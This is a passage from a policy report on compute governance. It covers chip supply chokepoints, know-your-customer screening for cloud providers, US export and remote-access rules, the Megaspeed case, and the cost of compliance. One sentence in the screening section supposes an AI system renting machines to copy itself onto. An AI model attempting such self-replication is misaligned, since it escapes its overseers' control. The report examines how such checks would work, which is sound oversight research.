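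Lithography is the part of the supply chain most likely to keep a single supplier, ASML. Nvidia's next three generations of chips will take until 2031 or 2032 at its current pace. A Chinese lithography machine might appear towards the end of that period, but it would probably serve Chinese factories first. Governments could use ASML's position to restrict chip production, but only slowly, because blocking sales of new machines doesn't affect the ones TSMC already has.

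Leading-edge fabrication is therefore the more useful chokepoint. TSMC fabricates almost every advanced AI chip made outside China and can stop production within weeks. The clearest sign of this chokepoint weakening would be a major designer moving production of its best accelerator to Samsung or Intel and shipping it in large numbers.

Chip design could also remain a chokepoint, even as Nvidia loses share. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 97% of the AI compute counted at the end of 2025, and all four are American. A US rule would now need to cover four companies instead of one, which is hardly more difficult. Controlling chip sales would become difficult if dozens of companies sold to any buyer, or if Huawei began exporting in large quantities.

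## What can a compute provider see and stop, and what must it do by law?

Rules for chipmakers can limit how many accelerators a company or country obtains, but regulators learn little from them about how the chips are then used. The firm that runs the data centre knows much more, because it has to measure its customers' use to bill them, and it can also cut them off. US law has so far made little use of these abilities, and the rules now in force mostly apply to exporting chips, not renting them out.

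### Checking customers as banks do

Banks must verify who their customers are, find out who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out accelerators. At the time, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them.

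The scheme would apply only to providers with enough accelerators for a training run above a compute threshold, and only to customers whose use approached it. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2, a level only a handful of models had reached. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the burden would fall on companies that could afford it. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. The scheme would miss some dangerous models, such as those that could help design chemical weapons, which already existed and needed little compute.

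Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of the "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also keep a record of the large rentals it granted and refused.

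The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. A customer might match by having an unclear source of funds, requesting far more compute than today's best models need, or appearing on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The government could then order the provider to stop serving that customer.

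Very large customers are hard to overlook because an order for thousands of accelerators usually goes through a sales team. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall far below or far above the threshold. For the few in between, the provider would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. The checks could also catch an AI system trying to rent machines to copy itself onto, because it would have to pass as a legal entity.

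Egan and Heim preferred this to relying on chip sales controls alone because a chip that has left the country can't be recalled, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster that the US can't see. A provider can end a rental. An American cloud company could rent a Chinese university fifty chips for a month, refuse a military laboratory ten thousand, and later reverse either decision. A complete ban on Chinese customers would send them to other countries' clouds or speed up China's own chip industry, so Egan and Heim proposed requiring a licence only for renting above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List. Their argument is strong as long as the provider is honest and within reach of American law, but a provider that is neither is no easier to control than a buyer of chips.

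Banking also shows how a reporting rule can fail. The US required banks to report large transactions from 1972, but few complied until regulators began enforcing the rule in 1985. A $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston that year led banks to file many more reports, but it also led more customers to try to evade them. Fighting financial crime cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, although screening a few dozen very large compute customers would cost far less.

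### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four roles in regulating AI: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Some are much easier to perform than others.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. It controls the locks, the guards, the network and the basic software on the machines, while the customer manages its own staff and passwords. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state. That is a serious weakness, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can use the model without the chips needed to train it.

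Record keeping is the easiest role because providers already store most of the relevant information for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. If an AI system causes harm, these records can help investigators find out who trained it and where. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep the details private in most cases and hand them over only in response to a legal demand.

A provider acting as a verifier has to actively check what its customers tell it. If a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider can compare that claim with the customer's pattern of compute use. A provider could also ask for proof that the customer had notified the government of a large training run before giving it access to the machines.

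A provider can enforce a rule by cutting a customer off, slowing its work, or holding back part of its capacity until a regulator approves. Providers can already suspend any account, but they can't stop one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data, which they normally promise not to look at. They can also interrupt a training run, but once the run is finished, the customer can copy the model and run it on somebody else's machines.

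### What the meter shows

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table shows what providers know.

| Information | Does the provider hold it? | What it can show | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer is | False details or shell companies |
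| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most work the customer could have done | Almost impossible within one provider |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job looks like training | By changing the job, which probably slows it |
| Activity inside each chip and its memory | Some providers | A closer estimate of the work done | By changing the job, which probably slows it |
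| Code, data and training settings | No | What the model is and what it learned from | Not applicable |

A provider can calculate the maximum size of a training run from the bill alone. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the provider multiplies that figure by the number of chips and seconds billed. Real jobs fall short of this peak, and Heim and colleagues assume they reach 34% of it. The next table applies this to 90-day rentals and the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

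| H100s rented for 90 days | Most operations possible | Operations at 34% of peak | Could a single run pass 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 20,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Only above 64% of peak |
| 60,000 | 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 90 days needs around 60,000 H100s, but their own assumption about utilisation implies roughly 38,000. Either way, a provider can use invoices to rule out nearly all of its customers as candidates for such a run. For a customer in the middle row, it would need better evidence, such as the machines' power use or readings from counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they have executed.

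A customer's total compute use can also exceed that of its largest training run. Developers try out many designs before the main run, and Egan and Heim note that the whole process can take two to four times as much compute as the run. A customer that has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations may have trained nothing larger than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It may even have trained nothing, because 10,000 H100s answering users' questions for a year at 34% of peak also perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To apply a training threshold fairly, the provider has to know what kind of work the chips are doing.

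### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. They exchange results constantly over a fast internal network, stay busy at a fairly steady rate, and send little data to the outside world. During inference for the public, small groups of chips answer separate requests, traffic flows constantly to and from the internet, and the load rises and falls with users' daily schedules. A provider can observe these patterns without reading the customer's stored data. The providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often collected such measurements already, to improve how their services ran.

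A sensible process would first rule out customers with too few chips to train a frontier model, such as those with 500. The provider would then ask the remaining customers to declare what they were doing, compare the declarations with its measurements, perhaps using a trained classifier, and investigate any mismatch.

The best published results come from sorting small jobs by type, which is a different task from spotting a frontier training run among commercial workloads. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved with 95% accuracy. Other researchers had similar success with different kinds of computing job, some of them using only power draw. Researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were more uniform than real customers' work would be.

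Even 95% accuracy may be too low, because frontier runs are so rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch nine or ten of the real runs and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs. If the provider reported every flagged job to the regulator, roughly five out of six reports would be wrong. The provider could check the roughly 60 flagged jobs by hand, but it shouldn't report customers automatically.

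Training methods also change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the training run is the same work as inference. A classifier that relied on communication between the chips could miss such a run, though the lack of traffic with outside users might still reveal it. Heim and colleagues expect that providers will have to keep updating their detection methods as algorithms and hardware develop.

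A customer may also disguise its work, for example by adding pointless network traffic or varying the load. This probably slows the job down, and a 20% slowdown is expensive on a cluster that costs millions of dollars a day. But a developer that expects a regulator to forbid its run might accept the expense. Measurements are therefore best for catching careless customers and checking honest ones. The identity check and the chip count are much more reliable against a determined customer, at least while it keeps all its work with one provider.

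### Privacy and trade secrets

Heim and colleagues reject the simplest form of verification, letting providers read customers' code and data. But usage figures can be sensitive too. A rival that knows when a developer started using 50,000 chips, and how steadily it has used them, can estimate how large the next model will be and roughly when it will appear. Two of Anthropic's providers, SpaceX and Google, are also its rivals, and a law requiring providers to analyse their customers' work would give them an official reason to look more closely at Anthropic's.

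European data protection law mainly protects individuals, so it offers companies only limited help. It would cover the directors' birth dates and home addresses that a KYC scheme collects, but not a company's record of chip-hours.

Foreign customers also worry that the provider's government will get access to what the provider knows about them. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with Washington. That might reassure a French company, but the United States would depend on how quickly France passed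 the information on.

Confidential computing could reduce the conflict between privacy and oversight. Some processors, including the H100, have a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement about what it ran. A developer might use such a statement to prove that it had carried out a safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Researchers had not yet proved the method in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. Unless developers have a duty to supply such proofs, confidential computing makes oversight harder, because the provider cannot see inside the protected area even when it has good reason to look.

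### The American rule that never took effect

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies, the closest the United States has come to having one. The proposal drew on two presidential orders. President Trump's January 2021 order told the department to make infrastructure-as-a-service providers verify their account holders, to catch foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

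The proposal was wider than Egan and Heim's scheme because it would have made providers, and foreign resellers of their services, identify every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, however small the rental. A presidential advisory committee had already criticised checks on that scale as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American cloud companies. The proposal was narrower because it would have required no checks on American customers. The reports on training would have covered only foreign customers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The department could have told a provider to restrict an account, or customers from a whole country, but only after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It therefore could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model just because the model might later prove dangerous.

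The department appears never to have finalized the rule, and a proposed rule is not binding. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the training reports lost their legal basis, but the identity checks did not, because they rested on an earlier order of Trump's own. In June 2026 members of Congress were still trying to make it easier for cloud companies to report suspicious customers voluntarily, which also suggests that the law does not require companies to identify and report them. Cloud companies must still obey sanctions and answer warrants, as other companies do.

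### Screening through chip licences

Several measures that took effect mention KYC or remote access but are not cloud KYC rules. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has put its conditions on chip sales.

The clearest example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The exporter must show, for instance, that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and that it will ship no more than half as many of that product to China as to customers in the United States.

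The conditions also cover rentals. The company receiving the chips must apply "rigorous" KYC procedures so that unauthorised people can't use them remotely. The application must describe those procedures and list any remote users based in, or with parent companies based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The receiving data centre must also manage and limit what its customers do with the chips, including training and inference.

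These terms are stricter than anything an American cloud company faces when it rents out H200s in Virginia, but they will be hard to enforce. The company doing the screening will usually be in China, where American officials can't easily inspect it and a 2017 law requires companies to help the intelligence services when told to. The bureau's most practical sanction is probably to refuse the next licence.

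On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary is (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company's office in Singapore therefore can't buy the chips unless the exporter has a licence, but this rule alone did not stop it from renting them from a Singaporean data centre that had bought them legally.

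The Commerce Department addressed such rentals on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule, which it linked to "rapid advancements in cloud computing". According to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026), exporters will need an additional licence to send chips to companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and any other country where the US sees an unusually high risk of diversion. If the licences carry conditions like those of January, data centres in countries such as Malaysia will have to screen their customers before data centres in the US do.

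This approach works only because so few companies make the chips. The US has little direct authority over a Malaysian cloud company, but that company can't get good accelerators without American permission. The rule could still work if a hundred new cloud companies opened in Malaysia, as long as the bureau could process their applications and check that the companies kept their promises. Enforcement may be the main difficulty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that weekend, "we have all the rules we need, we just need them enforced."

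The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chip exports much more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the rule in May 2025, saying it burdened industry needlessly and caused friction with countries placed in its second tier. The bureau then issued guidance to help exporters recognise diversion, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*.

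### Bills on remote access

Congress could give the department direct power over rentals. The House of Representatives passed the main bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It would amend the 2018 export control law, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Its Senate sponsors wanted the change because that law doesn't explicitly mention remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

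The bill would let the department treat some rentals much like exports, but it doesn't list customer checks. The House Rules Committee's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a version that a congressman offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary makes a finding about it. The definition includes access on a "negligent" basis. If the department held providers to that standard, they would have a strong reason to check their customers even without an explicit KYC rule.

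The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote and appears not to have become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment as likely additions to the Senate's defence bill, but not this one. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

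The Cloud Security Act would do less. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that companies needed legal clarity before they would report. That is plausible, since a company that hands over information about a customer may break its own contract or a privacy law. But the bill would require nothing of a provider that preferred not to know about misuse. It appears not to have passed.

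### Other countries

In 2023, Egan and Heim reviewed the positions of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia to assess whether they might join an American KYC scheme, not to describe existing schemes. At the time, Japan saw no need for further AI regulation, and the UK was considering how to measure compute but was wary of burdening business. The EU has since passed its AI Act, which places its main duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI. Heim and colleagues criticised the draft Act and Biden's order for lacking practical means of checking compliance, such as random inspections.

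Providers in these countries have other duties. The EU requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their power capacity, energy use and data traffic. That threshold is low enough to include sites with only a few hundred accelerators. The reports are for environmental purposes and don't identify customers, but a regulator could use them to list sites to ask about. European law also requires cloud companies to deal with terrorist material and images of child abuse, so the idea of providers policing customers is not new there.

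Egan and Heim's long-term model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for checks on bank customers and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Listed countries then find it harder to do business with foreign banks. An equivalent for compute could refuse advanced chips to countries that didn't screen rentals. Getting governments to cooperate could be harder than in finance, because nearly all of them want to stop terrorist financing, while some may see a lightly regulated cloud industry as a way to attract investment.

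### When the developer owns the machines

Rules on renting out compute don't apply when a company trains on its own hardware, as Google DeepMind does. Google's data-centre staff have all the information described above, but Google has no commercial reason to report itself.

Egan and Heim said their scheme could include in-house computing, but thought the government would probably need new powers to cover it. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. They see a similar problem where a provider and a developer are close partners, as Microsoft was with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, because both gain if the developer moves quickly and both might slant a report. Their suggestions include rewards for whistleblowers, licences for the operators of very large clusters, and rules to keep providers independent of the customers they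 check.

American policy briefly covered these companies. Biden's order required anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and computing power to the government. This requirement and the duty to report the largest training runs applied to companies that used their own clusters as well as those that rented them out. Nobody independent would have checked the reports, and both requirements ended with the order.

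## Does customer screening still work when there are many providers?

If four providers refuse a customer, it can still buy compute from a fifth that doesn't screen carefully. The least careful provider therefore sets the real standard, and the more providers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is careless.

Suppose each provider independently has a 2% chance of lax screening, meaning it would accept a customer the rules tell it to refuse. The chance that all n providers screen properly is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that at least one is lax is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>. The table also shows results for higher and lower chances of lax screening.

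| Chance that any one provider is lax | 5 providers | 10 providers | 100 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |

With 100 providers, the risk stays at 9.6% only if each provider is lax no more than one time in a thousand. A supervisor would struggle even to measure a rate that low.

### What the sum leaves out

A provider with lax screening matters only if it can host the job. Most of the roughly 200 neoclouds are far too small for a frontier training run. If six firms have a big enough cluster, the chance that at least one is lax is 11%, and another hundred small neoclouds wouldn't change that. A shortage lowers the risk further, because a lax firm with no spare machines can't take the job. But a large share of the neoclouds could host a job that needs 1,000 accelerators, so they do add to the risk for jobs of that size.

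Providers in the same country share a regulator, so their failures are also not independent. Suppose that nine countries out of ten have no lax providers, while in the tenth one provider in five is lax. The average is still 2%. If 100 providers all sit in one country picked at random, the chance that at least one is lax is 10%, compared with 87% if failures were independent. If ten sit in each country, the chance is 89%, because ten of them are in the country with lax providers. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether new providers open in well-supervised countries.

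A single government decision can loosen the rules for every exporter at once, however careful their staff are. According to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the way for chip sales to these firms in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The 2% itself probably rises with competition, at least when chips are plentiful. A customer that rents 1,000 accelerators for a year at $2.80 an hour each pays $24.5 million. In a shortage, a provider that turns this customer away can rent the machines to the next one in the queue and loses almost nothing. In a glut, the machines stand idle, and the provider saves only the electricity and a little staff time. It was therefore fairly easy to ask providers to be selective in autumn 2026, but it would be much harder during a price war.

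### Renting what they could not buy

The US has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced chips directly since 2022. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that they began leasing computing power in South-east Asia instead, where data centres could hold the chips legally. The best-documented case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba set up a Singapore subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to $474 million in advance that June, according to corporate records cited by Bloomberg and summarised in The Next Web's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit in its Megaspeed crackdown* (2026). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba. At $2.80 an hour each, $474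 million would rent about 19,000 H100s for a year.

An identity check would have given Megaspeed no new information, because it already knew who was paying. Megaspeed also had little reason to turn the customer away. It began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment, and neoclouds commonly wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy any. The 2% calculation assumes that a provider already exists when it judges each applicant, but a provider that buys its chips with an applicant's deposit cannot judge that applicant impartially.

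Whether American law already forbade such rentals is disputed. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves to unauthorised users, which would be plainly illegal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba said that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips" subject to American restrictions and that it would seek every legal remedy, so a court may eventually examine the evidence. Bloomberg could not determine which findings led the Commerce Department to blacklist Apex.

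The authorities moved slowly. They opened their inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive. By October 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate, Megaspeed had received American chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025). The department put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List in November 2026, 29 months after Apex's payment, while a large training run takes about three months.

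Governments that host data centres can change policy faster than that. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry looked into reports that a Chinese company was training language models there on Nvidia servers, and said that such servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (MLex, *Malaysia to probe use of Nvidia, AI chips for LLM training*, 2025). By November 2026, the trade minister was telling operators to comply with Washington's new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week later, the government advised every operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). One notice could reach all 55 data centres then operating in Malaysia.

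Even a list of seven companies can cause problems. The American list places PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's ministry replied that the company isn't a Malaysian entity, and it is an Indonesian subsidiary.

The Commerce Department's interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers such rentals directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days, until mid-February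 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Colossus 1 has 400 times that much computing power. The rule counts machines in different data centres together if they are networked to work as one, but many neoclouds can still offer enough computing power to reach the limit.

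AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Chinese companies anticipated the move and were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad in the week before it. If a government's plans leak before it has a rule in place, the rentals it wants to stop may briefly increase.

### The banks' record

KYC has a poorer record in finance than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) implies when it calls compute KYC "a natural extension of its success in finance". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Seizures are an incomplete measure, since nobody knows how much crime the checks deter.

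The closest test of the weakest-link argument comes from companies that set up other companies. For *Global Shell Games*, political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in over 180 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company without revealing its owner. International standards require the firms to identify owners. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. At that rate, a customer who gets replies from four firms has a 93% chance of finding at least one lax firm. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the US, perhaps because regulators had watched the havens more closely.

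Supervisors have also had trouble with very small institutions. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau fined North Dade, a Florida credit union with five employees and about $4 million in assets, $300,000. It had moved roughly $2 billion in a year for money-transfer firms and similar businesses with hardly any checks. The Internal Revenue Service supervises most money transmitters outside the banking system. Its inspector general titled a 2018 audit *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact on Compliance*. Violations found by examiners seldom led to penalties.

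Large banks also fail to stop money laundering. TD Bank, one of the ten largest in the US, pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after criminals moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Similarly, a cloud market with five providers is safer than one with a hundred only if the five screen their customers properly, and one lax hyperscaler could supply a dangerous customer with more compute than any lax neocloud could.

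Compute has two advantages over banking. North Dade could pass on $2 billion because the money wasn't its own, but a provider with 2,000 accelerators can't rent out 50,000 unless it resells a bigger firm's machines, in which case the bigger firm can also check the customer. Banks also have to find a few criminals among millions of customers, while a frontier-scale screening rule might concern a few dozen. Egan and Heim treated the financial model as a starting point that would need stress-testing with the industry, which seems about right. Bank KYC is a fair guide to how well screening would work for thousands of small rentals, but a rather pessimistic one for very large jobs.

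Banks often responded to the rules by avoiding customers instead of checking them. In a 2018 study, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts to customers they considered high-risk. A neocloud could easily do the same to foreign universities and start-ups.

### Five million dollars a year

Some screening costs, such as a compliance office at a hypothetical $5 million a year, are the same however much a provider sells.

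| GPU-hours sold per year | Accelerators, running nonstop | Compliance cost per GPU-hour | Share of a $2.80 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 571,000 | $0.001 | 0.04% |
| 1 billion | 114,000 | $0.005 | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 11,400 | $0.05 | 1.8% |
| 17.5 million | 2,000 | $0.29 | 10% |

A flat duty therefore favours large firms. The Accountability Office found the same pattern in eleven banks' compliance costs for 2018. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

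For a provider with 11,400 accelerators, the 5 cents an hour is a minor cost, less than a fifth of the 27-cent advantage that a hyperscaler already has over a neocloud from cheaper borrowing in the earlier loan example. For the provider with 2,000 accelerators, compliance costs slightly more than 27 cents an hour, which might well put it out of business. But $5 million is probably too high for a firm with three big customers. If it spent $500,000 on a basic system and $50,000 on each large customer, the total would be $650,000, or less than 4 cents an hour.

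Uncertainty about the rules can cost a neocloud more than obeying them. If lenders worried that it might lose its licence and charged 14% interest instead of 12%, a four-year loan would cost it another 8 cents an hour. Something like this is happening in Malaysia, where bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply with American rules, could struggle to raise money.

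The new American rule also directly favours US companies. It requires a licence to ship chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts buyers headquartered in the US if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A US hyperscaler building in Johor can therefore get its chips without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian rival has to apply.

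Flat duties make screening easier only if someone checks that providers carry them out. If costs drove 80 of 100 providers out of business, and the survivors were as careful as the firms that left, the chance of at least one lax provider would fall from 87% to 33%. But a provider that skips its checks also avoids the $5 million cost and can undercut a compliant rival of the same size by 5 cents an hour, so the compliant firms may close first. If two of the original 100 were lax and both were among the 20 survivors, one survivor in ten would be lax, and a customer that approached providers at random would find a lax one much sooner than before.

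### Standard checks for a standard product

Commoditization could also make customer screening cheaper. If all providers sell the same compute hours on similar contracts, they can ask customers the same questions, and a customer who has answered them for one provider doesn't need to answer them again for another.

With a shared registry, a developer could prove its identity and ownership once and show the result to every provider. If a check costs $50,000, screening a customer that buys from ten providers would cost $50,000 instead of $500,000. The registry could also record refusals, which would help catch customers who try one provider after another until one accepts them. If 2% of providers are lax and a customer approaches providers at random, it will receive 49 refusals on average before one accepts it. A regulator could start asking questions after the third, whereas without a registry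 each provider would know only about its own refusal. This doesn't help when a customer already knows which provider to approach, as Apex did. A wrong entry would also spread to every provider at once, and the registry would list who was about to train a large model, which developers would strongly object to.

Governments could license providers instead of individual sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a step in this direction in October 2024, when it let data centres in some countries apply for approval under its validated end-user programme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that once a data centre meets strict standards, including physical and cyber security, American exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. A provider that expects to earn $20 million a year from approved customers also has good reason to refuse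 a barred one that offers $5 million, if accepting could mean losing its licence.

That deterrent depends on inspections. An agency with the staff for 20 inspections a year can visit ten providers twice each, but could visit each of 200 providers only once a decade. If a barred customer is worth $5 million to a provider and the chance of being caught is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make accepting the customer unprofitable on average. Many small firms could not pay that. The regulator can hire more inspectors, and if each inspection cost $200,000, visiting 200 providers every year would cost $40 million. That is a large sum for a small agency but only about one day of Anthropic's rent at the Colossus sites, so the industry could afford it.

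Exempting small rentals removes most of the cost of screening and also exempts most providers, since a firm that can't host a covered job has no customers to screen. The number of providers that must screen depends almost entirely on the threshold. A rule set at 750 H100s covers much of the neocloud industry, while one set at 20,000 might cover a few dozen firms.

Attaching the screening duty to chip sales, as the American licences do, works better than the other options when there are many providers, but it is weaker on chips that have already shipped. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed kept the chips it had. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the bureau's 2026 guidance on chip licences also let legitimate data centres keep using their installed chips until further notice. The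 new rule relies partly on host governments to check data centres abroad. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

### When dispersion defeats screening

With many providers, customer screening fails when the worrying jobs are small enough for most providers to host. If a model that could help design a chemical weapon needs only a few hundred accelerators, a customer can choose among hundreds of sellers, and at least one will be lax even if most are very careful. Screening also fails if lax providers cluster in countries that neither supervise them nor depend on American chips. Few such countries exist today because Huawei exports few chips, but there would be more if its exports grew.

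For jobs that need tens of thousands of connected accelerators, spreading compute across many providers mostly makes screening more expensive. The regulator has to license more firms, inspect more sites and run a registry, all of which it can do with enough money. A glut of compute would make this work harder, because providers are most eager for customers when they have spare capacity.

Jobs also move from the second group to the first as chips improve. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes roughly 38,000 H100s, but only about 11,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. The neocloud that sells 100 million hours a year, and for which compliance cost 5 cents an hour, could nearly host that run today if it gave the customer all its machines.

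## How would each outcome change the race between developers?

Screening rules determine who may rent compute, but its price and supply also affect how many developers can compete to build the most capable models and how cautious they can be. If there are few developers because large clusters are hard to rent, more cloud companies would bring in others, but they would make less difference if the obstacle is the high cost of developing a frontier model.

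### Is there room for only one developer?

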